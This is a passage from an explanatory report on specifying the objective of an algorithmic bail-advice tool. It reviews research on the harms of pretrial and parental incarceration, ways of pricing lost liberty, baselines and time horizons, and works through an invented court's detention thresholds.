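Comparing detained people with released people can't show how much of this harm jail causes, because judges tend to detain people with longer criminal records and weaker job prospects. Goldin, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, avoided this problem by using differences between bail judges. They studied more than 400,000 defendants arrested in Miami and Philadelphia between 2007 and 2014, who were assigned to bail judges more or less by chance, and linked the court files to tax records.

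An invented pair of judges shows how the method works. Each sees 1,000 similar defendants. The strict judge detains 500, of whom and of the rest 584 in all end up with convictions. The lenient judge detains 400, and 570 of the 1,000 end up with convictions. The estimated effect of detention is

(584 − 570) / (500 − 400) = 0.14,

or 14 percentage points for each person who went to jail because of the judge's strictness.

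This calculation assumes that the bail judge affects the verdict only through detention, which is plausible where a different judge, assigned separately, handles the trial. The calculation also assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would release. This is less plausible where judges follow different rules, as the Harris County magistrates did. A judge who is lenient overall may be harsh towards young defendants, for example.

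The table gives the main estimates, as Dobbie and Yang report them in their 2021 review.

| Outcome | Effect of detention (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Found guilty | +14 |
| In formal employment three to four years after the bail hearing | −9.4 |
| Missed a court date | −15.6 |
| Rearrested before the case ended | −18.9 |
| Rearrested after the case ended | +12.1 |

Detention raised convictions by 24 per cent of the rate among released defendants, mainly through guilty pleas. It had only a small and statistically insignificant effect on incarceration after the trial, which is consistent with people pleading guilty in return for time served. Detention lowered employment by 25 per cent of the rate among released defendants, and also reduced the use of unemployment insurance and of a tax credit for low-paid workers. Goldin and colleagues attribute these losses to the stigma of a conviction.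 They found that detention had no net effect on future crime, because the later rearrests offset those that jail had prevented.

The study can't show how many of the extra convictions were mistaken. Some defendants probably pleaded guilty to crimes they hadn't committed, while others were guilty and would have escaped conviction if released. A designer who counts all the lost wages as harm from detention treats both groups alike. That is defensible before trial, when the court must presume everyone innocent, but a prosecutor could fairly object that convicting guilty people is part of a court's job.

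The estimates also apply only to defendants about whom judges disagree, who made up about 13 per cent of the sample. They were much more likely than others to face misdemeanour or non-violent charges. Someone accused of murder, whom nearly every judge would detain, might lose more or less from detention. A system that re-ranks all defendants would also move people outside this 13 per cent, and the study provides little evidence about them.

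### Children with a parent in prison

Children whose parents go to prison do worse on average at school and in adult life, but many were already at a disadvantage. In American survey data that Norris, Pecenco and Weaver analysed, these children were more likely to have been born prematurely and to have had a low birth weight, neither of which a parent's imprisonment later in their childhood can have caused.

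*Children's Indirect Exposure to the U.S. Justice System* (Finlay, Mueller-Smith and Street, 2023) shows how many children could be affected. It links survey and administrative records for American children born between 1999 and 2005. About 9 per cent had a parent or another adult in their home go to prison during their childhood, 18 per cent had one with a felony conviction, and 39 per cent had one who faced a criminal charge. These figures measure exposure and do not show whether prison itself harmed the children.

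Studies that use the assignment of judges can separate the effect of a parent's incarceration from other differences between families, but they disagree about whether it harms children. *The Intergenerational Effects of Parental Incarceration* (Grönqvist, Niknami and colleagues, 2024) found large harms in Sweden, where a computer program assigned most criminal cases to judges at random. *The Effects of Parental and Sibling Incarceration* (Norris, Pecenco and Weaver, 2021) found benefits in Ohio. It used about 801,000 randomly assigned cases and traced defendants' children through birth records, according to USC's *Research finds some kids could see benefits from a parent's incarceration*. *Parental Incarceration and Children's Educational Attainment* (Arteaga, 2021) also found a benefit, using the records of about 90,000 low-income parents with convictions in Colombia.

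| Place | Effect on children when a parent goes to prison | Length of imprisonment |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Teenage convictions up 8.8 points; high school graduation down 14.1 points; employment at age 25 down 24.6 points | About three months on average |
| Ohio | Children's own incarceration down 4.9 points; better neighbourhoods in adulthood; no large effect on school performance | Often less than a year |
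| Colombia | 0.78 more years of schooling | More than four years |

Imprisoning a defendant could harm or help their family. It can take away a carer and an income, but it can also remove someone who is violent or addicted. Arteaga cites American research in which incarcerated men committed domestic violence at about four times the rate of other men.

All three studies measure the effect for marginal parents, those whom some judges would imprison and others would not, and these parents differ from place to place. Suppose prison helps a child by 10 points on some scale if the parent is dangerous at home and harms the child by 5 points otherwise. If 20 per cent of marginal parents are dangerous, the average effect is

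0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2.

If half are dangerous, the average is +2.5. The sign changes although each kind of child reacts in the same way in both places.

The evidence fits this explanation. Norris and colleagues' *Online Appendix for The Effects of Parental and Sibling Incarceration* reports that 15.4 per cent of the marginal parents in Ohio faced charges for violent offences, compared with 5.3 per cent in Sweden. For drug offences, the shares were 34.1 per cent in Ohio and 11.1 per cent in Sweden. Colombian courts send people to prison only for sentences longer than four years, so the marginal parent there has probably committed a more serious crime. Arteaga's estimates also suggest that children gain most when even a lenient judge would imprison the parent.

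The effect on parents differs too. In Ohio, prison reduced their offending and had no visible effect on evictions. In Sweden, it reduced their earnings and, in the 2024 version of the study, increased their chance of returning to prison. Norris and colleagues also suspect that seeing a parent go through the harsher American system deters some children from crime. They call all these comparisons speculative.

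The harm to children also depends on who else can care for them. When an Ohio father goes to prison, his children live with their mother in about 91 per cent of cases. When a mother goes to prison, her children live with their father in about 36 per cent of cases and are in state care in 12 per cent. In Sweden, the harms were larger when the convicted parent was the mother, or when the remaining parent had a low income or a drug or alcohol problem.

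None of these studies concerns pretrial detention. The nearest evidence comes from Dobbie and Yang (2022), who compared American counties. Children from poor families later ranked 0.66 percentiles lower in the income distribution in counties where the 1990 detention rate was 10 percentage points higher. Counties that detain more people may differ in many other ways, so the link may not be causal. The Colombian gains are a poor guide to what the children of marginal bail defendants would experience, because those defendants mostly face minor or non-violent charges.

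### Prices for lost work and lost liberty

In *Toward an Optimal Bail System*, Yang (2018) gave judges at a meeting a list of the monetary costs of detaining a marginal defendant, based on the Miami and Philadelphia study.

| Item | Cost per detention |
|---|---|
| Lost freedom | $158 to $2,015 |
| Lost earnings | $18,960 |
| Lost tax credits and unemployment benefits | $10,041 |
| 14.4 extra days in jail | $288 |
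| Net increase in later crime | $26,123 to $70,104 |
| Fewer missed court dates | −$185 |
| Total | $55,385 to $101,223 |

The item for later crime is the largest and least certain, since the study found no net effect on the chance of future crime. Without it, the defendant's own losses still come to about $29,000 to $31,000. The $10,041 in lost benefits may not be a cost to society, because the government saves what the defendant loses. The list also leaves out harm to relatives, which would raise the total, and any crime that the threat of detention deters, which would lower it.

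The price of lost freedom is small in Yang's list, but it depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *Optimal Bail and the Value of Freedom* (Abrams and Rohlfs, 2011) infers it from what defendants would pay to get out of jail. The paper uses a 1980s experiment in Philadelphia that gave bail guidelines to randomly chosen judges. Similar defendants therefore faced different bail amounts, and the researchers could see how many paid at each amount. The paper estimates that the typical defendant would pay about $1,000 for 90 days of freedom, or $11 a day. At that rate, 14.4 days are worth $160, close to the lower figure in Yang's list.

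Measuring the harm of jail by what defendants will pay to avoid it can make poor defendants seem indifferent to jail. Defendants detained in Miami and Philadelphia had an average formal income of $4,524 a year, and someone with no savings can't pay $5,000 to stay out of jail, however much they want to. Using this measure would also treat jailing a poor person as less harmful than jailing a rich one.

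In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), Mayson and Stevenson compared the harms of jail and crime without using money. They asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a particular crime or spend a particular time in jail. The median respondent considered one day in jail about as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. Mayson and Stevenson argue that the law doesn't allow courts to discount a defendant's suffering, because that would amount to punishment before conviction.

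The two methods lead to opposite policies. At $11 a day, six months of lost freedom add about $2,000 to the cost of detention in the invented court, which raises the threshold from 20 to 27 per cent, and the court still detains 300 people. On the survey's figures, detaining someone for more than three days does more harm than good even if it is certain to prevent a robbery, so the court would detain nobody for six months to prevent one. Survey answers are hypothetical, and many respondents have presumably never been jailed or robbed. They may fear jail more than defendants who have been there, but they may also fear crime more than its victims do. The survey is still the better basis for an objective, because the amount of money people have doesn't limit their answers.

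### A price, a cap or a penalty

A designer who uses prices adds the side effects to K, the cost of a detention in the threshold formula. Suppose each detention in the invented court costs the defendant and the family $6,000, on top of the jail's $6,000. This raises K to $12,000 and the threshold to 40 per cent. The court now detains only the 100 people at highest risk and releases the 200 with minor charges whom it detained before. Police will rearrest 60 of those 200, at a cost of $1.8 million, but avoiding 200 detentions saves $2.4 million.

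The $6,000 figure doesn't have to be exact, because any value between $3,000 and $9,000 leads to the same 100 detentions. The 200 defendants and their families avoid $1.2 million of harm, but the victims of up to 60 more offences get nothing in return. A court that uses this figure should at least tell the public about both groups.

Instead of setting a price, officials could cap detentions, for example by letting the system advise detention for at most 100 of every 1,000 defendants. For the groups in the invented court, this cap has the same result as the $12,000 price. But if the objective counts only rearrests, the system will always advise detaining as many people as the cap allows. In a month when nobody's risk was above 5 per cent, it would still advise jailing 100 people.

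A cap on detentions also doesn't determine who bears the harm. Kleinberg and colleagues list lost freedom, effects on families, a higher chance of a guilty finding and lower future employment among the costs of jail, but their model doesn't predict any of these. Keeping the jailing rate at the judges' level keeps detentions from rising, but the model detains different people. If those people are more likely to have jobs or young children, total harm can rise while the jail population stays the same. Officials could check for this before adopting a ranking by comparing the people it would detain with those the judges detain.

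With a penalty, officials first choose a baseline, meaning a state of affairs that counts as no change, and the system loses credit for departing from it. If the baseline is release, the system might advise detention only when

p × C > K + m,

where p is the risk, C is the cost of an offence and m is a margin that detention has to clear. With K at $6,000 and m also at $6,000, the result is again 100 detentions. The arithmetic is the same as for a price, but the justification is different. The margin can express a burden of proof, so officials don't need to claim that they have measured a child's distress in dollars. It also applies equally to every defendant, whereas losses differ from person to person.

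### The baseline when the law presumes release

Choosing a baseline is a well-known difficulty in AI safety. *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares several, including the state of the world when the system starts and the state that would have resulted if the system had done nothing.

A baseline of either the starting situation or the system doing nothing gives odd results at a bail hearing. The defendant usually arrives from a police cell, so under the first baseline, release counts as the change and the system is penalized for advising it. The second baseline is ambiguous. If an advisory system gives no advice, the judge decides alone, so the baseline is whatever the judge would have done.

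That second baseline would turn an outcome objective partly into an imitation objective. Judges would detain the 45-year-old woman with a probability of 70 per cent, and her risk is 10 per cent. At the invented court's original prices, releasing her costs an expected $3,000 and detaining her costs $6,000. Suppose the objective adds a penalty of μ multiplied by the gap between the system's advice and the predicted probability that a judge would detain her. The gap is 0.7 for advice to release her and 0.3 for advice to detain her, so release carries an extra penalty of 0.4μ. Once μ exceeds $7,500, this outweighs the $3,000 advantage of release, and a penalty meant to prevent harm makes the system advise jail, the more harmful option.

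The law supplies a better baseline for most defendants. In *Salerno*, the Supreme Court described liberty as the norm and detention before trial as a limited exception. Dobbie and Yang trace the presumption of release to the Judiciary Act of 1789, which entitled defendants to bail unless they faced the death penalty. On this view, the baseline for a defendant with a job and a home is that she keeps both, even though she is in a cell when the hearing begins. Any jail time, or a condition such as an ankle monitor, counts as a departure from that baseline.

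The federal Bail Reform Act reverses the presumption of release for some charges, including serious drug offences, and the defendant must then produce evidence in favour of release. A single margin for all federal defendants would therefore misstate the law. A designer could set m to zero for these charges, but the harm to the defendant's family is just as great and would still belong in K.

Dobbie and Yang's 2019 proposals would make release the default in practice, at least for low-risk defendants. A form with "release" already filled in, and a space for the reasons for any other decision, would require departures from release to be justified, as the law usually does, and would work without a model.

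### Parents and childless defendants

Pricing each person's losses separately leads to different advice for people with the same risk. Suppose a parent and a childless defendant each have a 35 per cent chance of rearrest, and $3,000 of the $6,000 in side effects falls on children. For the parent, K is $12,000 and the threshold is 40 per cent, so the system advises release. For the childless defendant, K is $9,000 and the threshold is 30 per cent, so the system advises jail.

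The argument for this difference is that the child has done nothing wrong and will be harmed by the parent's sentence. The parent benefits only because their interests happen to match the child's. The United Nations' Bangkok Rules of 2010 similarly give preference to non-custodial sentences for women with dependent children where possible. The childless defendant can object that he must give up six months of liberty because he has no children. He may also have a sick mother or a partner who can't pay the rent alone, and a system that records only children would miss both. For decades, the American federal sentencing guidelines mostly supported his objection, stating that family responsibilities were not ordinarily a reason to depart from the usual range.

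The research on children makes a discount for parents harder to defend. If an Ohio designer included the measured effects on children in the objective, the benefits found there would lower K for parents, and the system would jail them at a lower risk than childless people. No bail law considered here allows detention for the good of the defendant's family, and it would be perverse to hold an unconvicted person because their absence might improve a child's prospects. Krakovna and colleagues' penalty avoids a similar problem by counting only the options a system closes off, not those it opens. A bail system could likewise count harms to families and ignore benefits, leaving dangerous parents to child protection agencies and the courts that supervise those agencies.

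Setting K separately for each defendant creates further inequalities. If K includes lost earnings, it is higher for a surgeon than for a cleaner. Dobbie and Yang also expect detention to do the most harm to people with no recent criminal record, because they have the most to lose from a first conviction. A long record would then count against a defendant twice, by raising his predicted risk and lowering the predicted harm of jailing him.

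In *A Line in the Sand*, Adler, Antoine and Varshney suggest a courtroom tool that estimates the danger incarceration poses to a particular person, although they also urge a moratorium on AI that affects people's liberty. Such a tool would have to predict jail's effect on that person, because a model that only predicts unemployment would give high harm scores to people who would be out of work whether or not they were jailed. The Miami and Philadelphia study estimates an average effect for marginal defendants, which is much easier to estimate than the effect on one person.

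For these reasons, it is safer for the objective to include a standard allowance for harm, the same for every defendant held for the same time, than to value the harm separately for each defendant. This follows the practice of valuing a robbery at an average cost, whatever the victim earns. The judge can still ask whether anyone depends on the defendant, and can check the answer in a way a model can't. If someone does and the judge still orders detention, the court can give the defendant time to arrange care for any children before they come home from school.

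## Counting effects that appear years later or across society

A man whom the invented court detains in 2026 might lose his job, fall into debt and commit a burglary in 2031 that he would otherwise not have committed. The court trained its system on cases that closed by 2025, so the training labels can't include that burglary. Most bail tools would leave it out anyway, because they count only what happens before the case ends. An objective's time horizon is how far into the future it counts effects, and extending it takes more than setting a later cut-off date.

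Waiting until 2031 wouldn't reveal whether jail caused the burglary, because in those five years the man may also have divorced, started drinking or moved to a street with more police. His file also leaves out other people his detention affected. *The Criminal and Labor Market Impacts of Incarceration* (Mueller-Smith, 2015) cites research finding that people leaving prison increased offending among peers who had not been to prison.

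Some effects appear only when a court applies a rule to everyone. If one judge releases ten more people, would-be thieves won't notice, but they may notice if a whole state stops jailing people for theft. Mueller-Smith reports that credible estimates range from 2.8 to 15 crimes prevented per year of imprisonment. The low estimates generally come from records of individual offenders, while the high ones can include effects on the wider population.

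### Offending after release

Custody prevents some crime while it lasts, but it could raise or lower crime after release. It may lower crime by frightening people or giving them training, or raise it by making them lose a job and introducing them to more experienced offenders. The Miami and Philadelphia bail study found that detention raised the rearrest rate after the case by 12 percentage points. Most other research concerns prison sentences after conviction, and three large studies reach conflicting results.

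Bhuller, Dahl and colleagues (2020), in *Incarceration, Recidivism, and Employment*, studied 33,548 Norwegian cases from 2005 to 2009. Courts there give each new case to the next judge on a list, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Comparing people who went to prison with people who didn't suggested that prison increases crime, even after adjusting for age, offence and other recorded facts. Comparing defendants who had strict judges with those who had lenient ones suggested that prison reduces crime.

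Mueller-Smith linked 2.6 million court records from Harris County, Texas, to jail, prison and wage records. The county assigned cases to courtrooms at random. A courtroom could be strict with drug offenders and lenient with thieves, so a single measure of strictness would be misleading. Such a measure showed almost no relation between a courtroom's use of incarceration and later charges, but a measure that varied by type of crime showed a clear relation.

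*How Does Incarceration Affect Reoffending?* (Rose and Shem-Tov, 2021) estimates this effect using North Carolina's sentencing guidelines instead of differences between judges. The guidelines turn a criminal record into points, and the permitted punishments change at certain totals. For one class of felony, moving from eight points to nine raises the chance of incarceration by 33 percentage points. Someone may have the extra point only because a court dealt with two old misdemeanours in consecutive weeks rather than the same one. People just above and just below a cut-off are therefore similar in most other ways.

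| Place | Effect of incarceration on offending |
|---|---|
| Norway | Chance of reoffending within five years down 29 points; 11 fewer charges per person |
| North Carolina | One year inside lowers the chance of a new arrest within five years by 6.7 points and of a return to prison by 14.8 points |
| Harris County (felonies) | Chance of a new offence down 3 to 6 points per quarter in custody, then up 4 to 7 points per quarter after release for each year served |

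Prison conditions probably explain part of the difference between Norway and Texas. Norwegian prisons invest in education and job training, and many are low-security open prisons. In Norway, the fall in crime came from people who had no job before prison. Incarceration raised their participation in job training by 35 percentage points and their employment within five years by 36 points, and it reduced their reoffending by 43 points. Among people who already had some attachment to work, employment dropped by 30 points, mostly because they lost the job they had, and offending didn't change significantly.

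In Harris County, Texas, each extra year of incarceration lowered employment after release by 3.6 percentage points. Among felony defendants who had stable earnings and were incarcerated for at least a year, employment fell by at least 24 percentage points. Mueller-Smith adds that because Texas imprisons so many people, defendants in borderline cases may be less dangerous there than elsewhere, so imprisoning them may prevent less crime.

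Neither explanation accounts for North Carolina, where American prisons seem to have reduced reoffending, as they did in the Ohio study of parents. Part of the reason is that the North Carolina figures record whether a person *ever* reoffended after sentencing. From the third year onwards, people who had gone to prison offended at the same monthly rate as people who had not. The lasting difference therefore seems to reflect largely the crime prevented while people were in prison, rather than reform.

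The figure for returns to prison also overstates the benefit of incarceration. People who avoid prison in North Carolina usually get probation, and a court can imprison them for breaking probation rules, such as those on alcohol or travel. Rose and Shem-Tov count this as a return to prison. Their arrest figures exclude such violations, and the five-year fall in arrests is 13 per cent instead of 29. Even so, differences in measurement don't fully explain the conflict between the unchanged monthly rate and the rise in Harris County.

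The Miami and Philadelphia estimate is the closest match for a bail tool, although it covers only defendants about whom judges disagree. The Norwegian result is less relevant because someone who spends three weeks in a county jail before trial gets none of the training that seems to have worked in Norway.

### Choosing a time horizon

The measured effect of a prison sentence can depend on the length of follow-up. In Harris County, a year in custody lowered the chance of a new felony-court or misdemeanour-court charge by about 6.0 percentage points in each of four quarters, or 24 points in total. After release, the chance rose by about 5.6 points a quarter. At that rate, the gain disappears a little over a year after release, but an evaluation that stopped at six months would still show a net reduction in charges. In North Carolina, a year in prison reduced returns to prison by 44 per cent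 at three years, 29 per cent at five and 21 per cent at eight.

Following people for eight years means relying on old cases. The North Carolina court records end in 2017, so eight years of arrests are available only for people sentenced by 2009, the year the state changed its guidelines. Prisons, policing and drug markets may have changed since. A designer who wants current evidence has to accept a short follow-up or use an early outcome to predict a later one.

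Such an early measure works only if it captures the ways in which detention affects the later outcome. Suppose records show that people who are rearrested before their case ends are 40 points more likely than others to be rearrested afterwards. In Miami and Philadelphia, detention lowered rearrests before the end of the case by 18.9 points. Using these as the early measure, a designer would predict a change in later rearrests of

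−18.9 × 0.40 ≈ −7.6 points.

The actual change was an increase of 12.1 points. Early rearrests predict later ones because both reflect how a person tends to behave, but jail reduces early rearrests by confining people. It also does harm that early rearrests don't capture, such as the loss of a job.

Employment is also a risky early measure, because the Norwegians who lost their jobs didn't offend significantly more. Earnings soon after prison can be a poor guide to later earnings. *Incarceration results in drops in short-term economic activity* (2023) reports American research that found an early drop but limited long-run effects. A court could still use an early measure to spot problems if it checks the measure against later outcomes for some of the same people.

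Once a designer has an estimate of the later effect, adding it to the objective is simple. The invented court currently sets K, the cost of a detention, at $12,000 and the cost of an offence at $30,000, so its threshold is 40 per cent and it detains the 100 people whose risk is 50 per cent. Suppose detention also raises the chance of a later offence by 15 points. This adds

0.15 × $30,000 = $4,500

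to K. The threshold becomes $16,500/$30,000, or 55 per cent, and the court detains no one.

Discounting gives later costs less weight by dividing a cost that arrives in t years by (1 + r)ᵗ, where r is the annual discount rate. The table assumes that the later offence comes in five years.

| Discount rate | Cost added to K | Detention threshold | People detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $4,500 | 55% | 0 |
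| 3% | $3,880 | 53% | 0 |
| 10% | $2,790 | 49% | 100 |

The advice changes at a discount rate of about 8.4 per cent, well above the 3.5 per cent that the British Treasury has long used for most public projects. Choosing among ordinary rates therefore makes no difference in this court. The estimated effect on later offending matters more. If it were 9 points instead of 15, the added cost would be $2,700 before any discounting, and the court would again detain 100 people.

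The discount rate matters a great deal over longer periods. A $10,000 harm to a defendant's child 20 years from now counts as about $5,500 today at a rate of 3 per cent, and about $1,500 at 10 per cent.

The county has good reason to discount future jail spending, because it can invest money it doesn't spend today. The case for discounting suffering is weaker, because a burglary in 2031 will distress its victim as much as one in 2026. Discounting also tilts this court towards detention, because the benefits of detention come before trial and the harms come later. A designer could discount financial costs and leave physical and emotional harm at full weight, but would first have to separate the two, because published estimates of the cost of crime combine them.

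### Deterrence when penalties follow predictions

People who never offend because they fear punishment don't appear in court files, however long the follow-up period. Mueller-Smith couldn't measure this general deterrence, so he calculated how much of it would offset the cost of a sentence. On the most conservative estimates, a one-year prison term for a marginal defendant has a net cost of $56,200 to $66,800. To break even, it would have to deter 2.5 robberies or 62 thefts by other people. Mueller-Smith considers that unlikely unless deterrence is as strong as the highest estimates in the literature, or prison has other large benefits.

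A designer of a sentencing tool could use the same calculation, but a bail tool shouldn't count the deterrence of other people as a benefit of detention, because jailing an unconvicted person to warn others would be punishment.

The way a court uses predictions can also weaken deterrence. Chen and Sigstad (2022), in *Machine Learning and Deterrence*, model a court that punishes people when their predicted probability of guilt exceeds a cut-off. The model separates evidence, which depends on whether the person committed the crime, from fixed characteristics such as sex or social status. To isolate the problem, they assume the machine estimates the probability of guilt perfectly.

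Let α be the share of a group that commits the crime, k the cut-off, and s the strength of the evidence, meaning its probability if the person is guilty divided by its probability if the person is innocent. The court punishes when

s > (1 − α)/α × k/(1 − k).

Suppose the cut-off is 90 per cent and the only evidence is a camera match, which occurs for 80 per cent of guilty people and 4 per cent of innocent people. A match has a strength of 20, and a non-match has a strength of about 0.21. The table shows what happens to three groups.

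| Share of the group that commits the crime | Strength of evidence required | People punished | Extra chance of punishment for committing the crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81 | Nobody | 0 points |
| 50% | 9 | Those with a camera match | 76 points |
| 98% | 0.18 | Everybody | 0 points |

Members of the mostly innocent group can offend without fear of punishment, because even a camera match leaves their predicted guilt at 69 per cent. Members of the mostly guilty group gain nothing by obeying the law, because the court punishes them even when the camera finds no match. Yet Chen and Sigstad prove that this rule is the best one for avoiding mistaken verdicts, in that no other rule lowers both the share of innocent people punished and the share of guilty people acquitted. If the court retrains the system as behaviour changes, their model always has a stable outcome in which everyone offends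 and never has one in which nobody does.

They propose requiring equally strong evidence against everyone. With a required strength of 9, offending would raise the chance of punishment by 76 percentage points in all three groups. This would lead to more mistakes. At first, 31 per cent of those punished in the mostly innocent group would be innocent, though requiring stronger evidence against everyone would reduce that figure. Courts already do something similar when they exclude evidence of bad character, which may help predict guilt but doesn't depend on whether the person committed this particular crime.

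A machine can't easily follow such a rule, because separating evidence from fixed characteristics requires knowing what the file would have contained if the person had been innocent. Chen and Sigstad would train the system on everything and then adjust each person's odds of guilt by the odds for people with the same known characteristics. They warn that this method relies on an untestable assumption, and they want lawyers or judges to inspect whatever the system treats as evidence.

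The result is a theorem about a simplified world in which potential offenders know how the court treats people like them. It applies most directly to systems that help decide guilt or guide settlements, and Chen and Sigstad note that deterrence isn't the main goal of bail. A risk score at sentencing has a different effect because it is used only after a conviction. It increases the punishment that high-risk people can expect for committing a crime and reduces it for low-risk people.

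Bernard Harcourt, a law professor, showed in *Against Prediction* (2007) why giving longer sentences to high-risk groups and shorter ones to low-risk groups can increase crime. The outcome depends on how strongly each group responds. Suppose longer sentences reduce thefts by a high-risk group from 100 to 96, while shorter ones raise thefts by a low-risk group from 50 to 58. Total thefts rise from 150 to 154, even though every prediction was accurate. If the high-risk group responded more strongly, the total could fall.

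Harcourt's argument leaves out the crimes that longer sentences prevent by keeping people locked up, which could outweigh a loss of deterrence. The argument still poses a problem for tools that rely on age. Mueller-Smith cites studies in which the sharp increase in penalties at adulthood did not reduce reoffending, so the young people whom risk tools score highest may respond little to harsher penalties. People do seem to respond when a known penalty depends on their next act. After a mass pardon in Italy, released prisoners had to serve their remaining sentence if they reoffended, and each extra month they stood to serve lowered their reoffending rate by 0.16 percentage points.

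### How detention raises later scores

Detention can raise a person's future risk scores even if it doesn't change how they behave. Suppose two men with identical histories face the same charge, and by chance one gets a strict judge who detains him while the other gets a lenient judge who releases him. In Miami and Philadelphia, detention raised the chance of a conviction from roughly 44 to 58 per cent, mainly because detained defendants pleaded guilty more often. If police arrest both men again two years later, and the local tool advises detention for anyone with a conviction, the chance that it advises detention is roughly 58 per cent for the first man and 44 per cent for the second.

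A tool can be well calibrated and still overstate the first man's risk. Its estimate for people with convictions is an average that includes both people whom a court would have convicted anyway and people who pleaded guilty to get out of jail. A conviction means something different for each group, but it looks the same in their files.

*Compounding Injustice* (Laufer, 2019), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, studies how such disadvantages build up. Using court records from Philadelphia, Laufer reports that incarceration increased later convictions even after adjustment for the usual predictors of risk. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of strict and lenient judges. Laufer also points out that since the late 1970s, many tools have considered employment, housing and mental health as well as criminal history. Those facts depend partly on the decisions of employers, landlords and psychiatrists,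 and a stay in jail can change them.

The thesis then uses Pólya's urn, a standard model of reinforcement. An urn starts with one red ball, standing for detention, and one black ball, standing for release. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw is two thirds. After three reds in a row it is four fifths. Two people who start with identical urns can end up with very different lives because of the first few draws.

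Real courts reinforce their early decisions much less than the urn does. Many tools also lower the score as a person gets older, and the PSA gives less weight to missed court dates that are more than two years old. Under such rules, the effect of a bad start can fade if the person stays out of court for a while, though people who are frequently stopped by the police have less chance of staying out.

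The invented court could count this effect. If each defendant is arrested once more, and detention now raises the chance of detention then by 14 percentage points, the added cost is 0.14 × $12,000 = $1,680. This raises the threshold from 40 to about 46 per cent, but the court still detains 100 people. A more direct remedy is to exclude from the score any conviction that followed a guilty plea in custody. The score would lose some accuracy, because many of those convictions reflect real crimes, but a judge's strictness would no longer count as evidence against the defendant.

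### Whether small changes last

In the urn model, small differences grow. Stevenson (2023), a law professor who does statistical research on criminal justice, argues in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* that this seldom happens in practice, at least when reformers try to bring it about. Stevenson claims that most reforms have little lasting effect when researchers test them in randomised trials.

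The broadest evidence is a 2006 survey of 122 trials from the previous 50 years, each of which had at least 100 participants and measured offending. The interventions ranged from therapy and job training to boot camps. Only 29 of the trials found a statistically significant improvement, and 45 found no improvement of any size.

An intervention that works in one trial often doesn't work in later ones. In a trial in Minneapolis, immediate arrest after a domestic violence call led to fewer repeat incidents over six months than giving advice or separating the couple. Campaigners used the result to support mandatory arrest laws across the United States. Only one of six later trials found a significant benefit.

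Stevenson attributes the pattern to what she calls stabilisers. A training programme may provide a temporary job, but whatever kept the person out of work before is still there when the programme ends. She thinks one gain rarely sets off a cascade of others, such as a job leading to a home and the home to less drug use.

Conversable Economist's *Pushback on Pessimism about Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) introduces a series of replies published in the magazine Vital City. Several concede the main point. *The Hubris of Social Scientists* calls the core claim correct, and *It's Hard to Change People* largely agrees but says that changing people's surroundings is easier. Trials that Stevenson cites, in which better street lighting and the clean-up of vacant land reduced crime, offer some support for this.

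Other replies in Vital City dispute the standard of proof. *Is Transformational Change the Only Thing That Matters?* objects that natural experiments, such as the chance assignment of defendants to judges, are strong evidence too. *Data In, Garbage Out* urges humility about what data can test as well as what programmes can do. *Why Does Reform Fail?* argues that working together on reform can build trust even if no one can measure a lasting change. *The Precautionary Principle* rejects the article as fundamentally flawed because practitioners and community members develop these experiments from experience. This answers the charge that academics are trying to engineer society, but the results are still disappointing.

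The survey's results are also more encouraging than the tone of the debate suggests. Of the 122 interventions, 29 produced statistically significant improvements. If none had worked, chance alone would have produced about three. Unpublished failures would narrow that gap, but probably not close it.

Randomised trials are a poor guide to whether harm lasts. As Stevenson notes, researchers can't ethically run a trial that makes people appreciably worse off, so these trials rarely impose anything as damaging as jail. Researchers can study jail through natural experiments, and the detained defendants in Miami and Philadelphia were still less likely to have a formal job three to four years after their bail hearing. A designer can therefore count lasting damage from detention even if the effects of most programmes fade.

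The argument supports caution about counting long-term benefits. Stevenson exempts direct effects, such as feeding hungry people by giving them food. A text message that gets someone to court next Tuesday also has a direct effect. A claim that the message will keep the person employed in 2031 needs much stronger evidence before that benefit belongs in the objective.

### A short objective, a range or no optimisation

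The objective could include only missed court dates, rearrests before trial and the standard allowance for harm, subject to fixed limits such as a maximum time in jail before a judge must review the case. The designer could then check every part of it against outcomes within a year or two. But leaving out later offending assumes that detention has no effect on it, which favours detention too much if the Miami and Philadelphia estimate is right.

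Another option is to calculate the advice under several estimates. The table does this for the invented court without discounting.

| Effect of detention on later offending | K | Detention threshold | People detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points lower | $7,500 | 25% | 300 |
| No effect | $12,000 | 40% | 100 |
| 15 points higher | $16,500 | 55% | 0 |

For 700 of the 1,000 defendants, the advice is release in every row, so the system can give it without deciding between the Norway and Texas evidence. Federal law also bars judges from lengthening a prison term to promote rehabilitation, and it would be even stranger to jail an unconvicted person because jail might improve them. If the court ignores the first row for this reason, the long-term evidence affects the advice for only the 100 people at highest risk.

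For those 100, the system could show the judge both results instead of an average. If the court wants a single answer, the presumption of release is a reason to favour release when the results are uncertain. That would mean releasing people with an even chance of rearrest, and a court might reasonably refuse to release someone whose likely offence is a serious assault.

A designer could also refuse to optimise. Laufer began the thesis expecting to study how to balance accuracy with transparency, but came to suspect that accurate prediction "might be utterly unsalvageable for criminal policy". A milder option is a system that reports the chance of a missed court date without giving advice. This avoids false precision about effects years away, but the judge still has to decide and knows no more about those effects than the designer does. Refusal works best where a simple rule can replace the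 forecast, such as automatic release for minor charges.

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that any fixed statement of an AI system's values will come to fit badly, because using the system changes the conditions the statement was written for. If a bail tool leads to more releases, for instance, fewer people will plead guilty to get out of jail, so a conviction in a later file will mean something different from one in an earlier file. But Spizzirri thinks the danger lies in objectives that no one can revise any more, and accepts that a fixed objective is often adequate for a narrow tool under outside supervision. A court could provide that supervision by setting a date for re-estimating the effect of detention on later offending, and suspending the system's advice to detain if there is no new estimate by then.

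## Testing the objective with judges who can overrule the advice

When judges can overrule a system, its advice helps only if it differs from what a judge would have done anyway and she changes her mind. Let a be the share of cases in which the two differ, f the share of those cases in which she gives way, and g the average benefit of a changed decision. The benefit per case is then

a × f × g.

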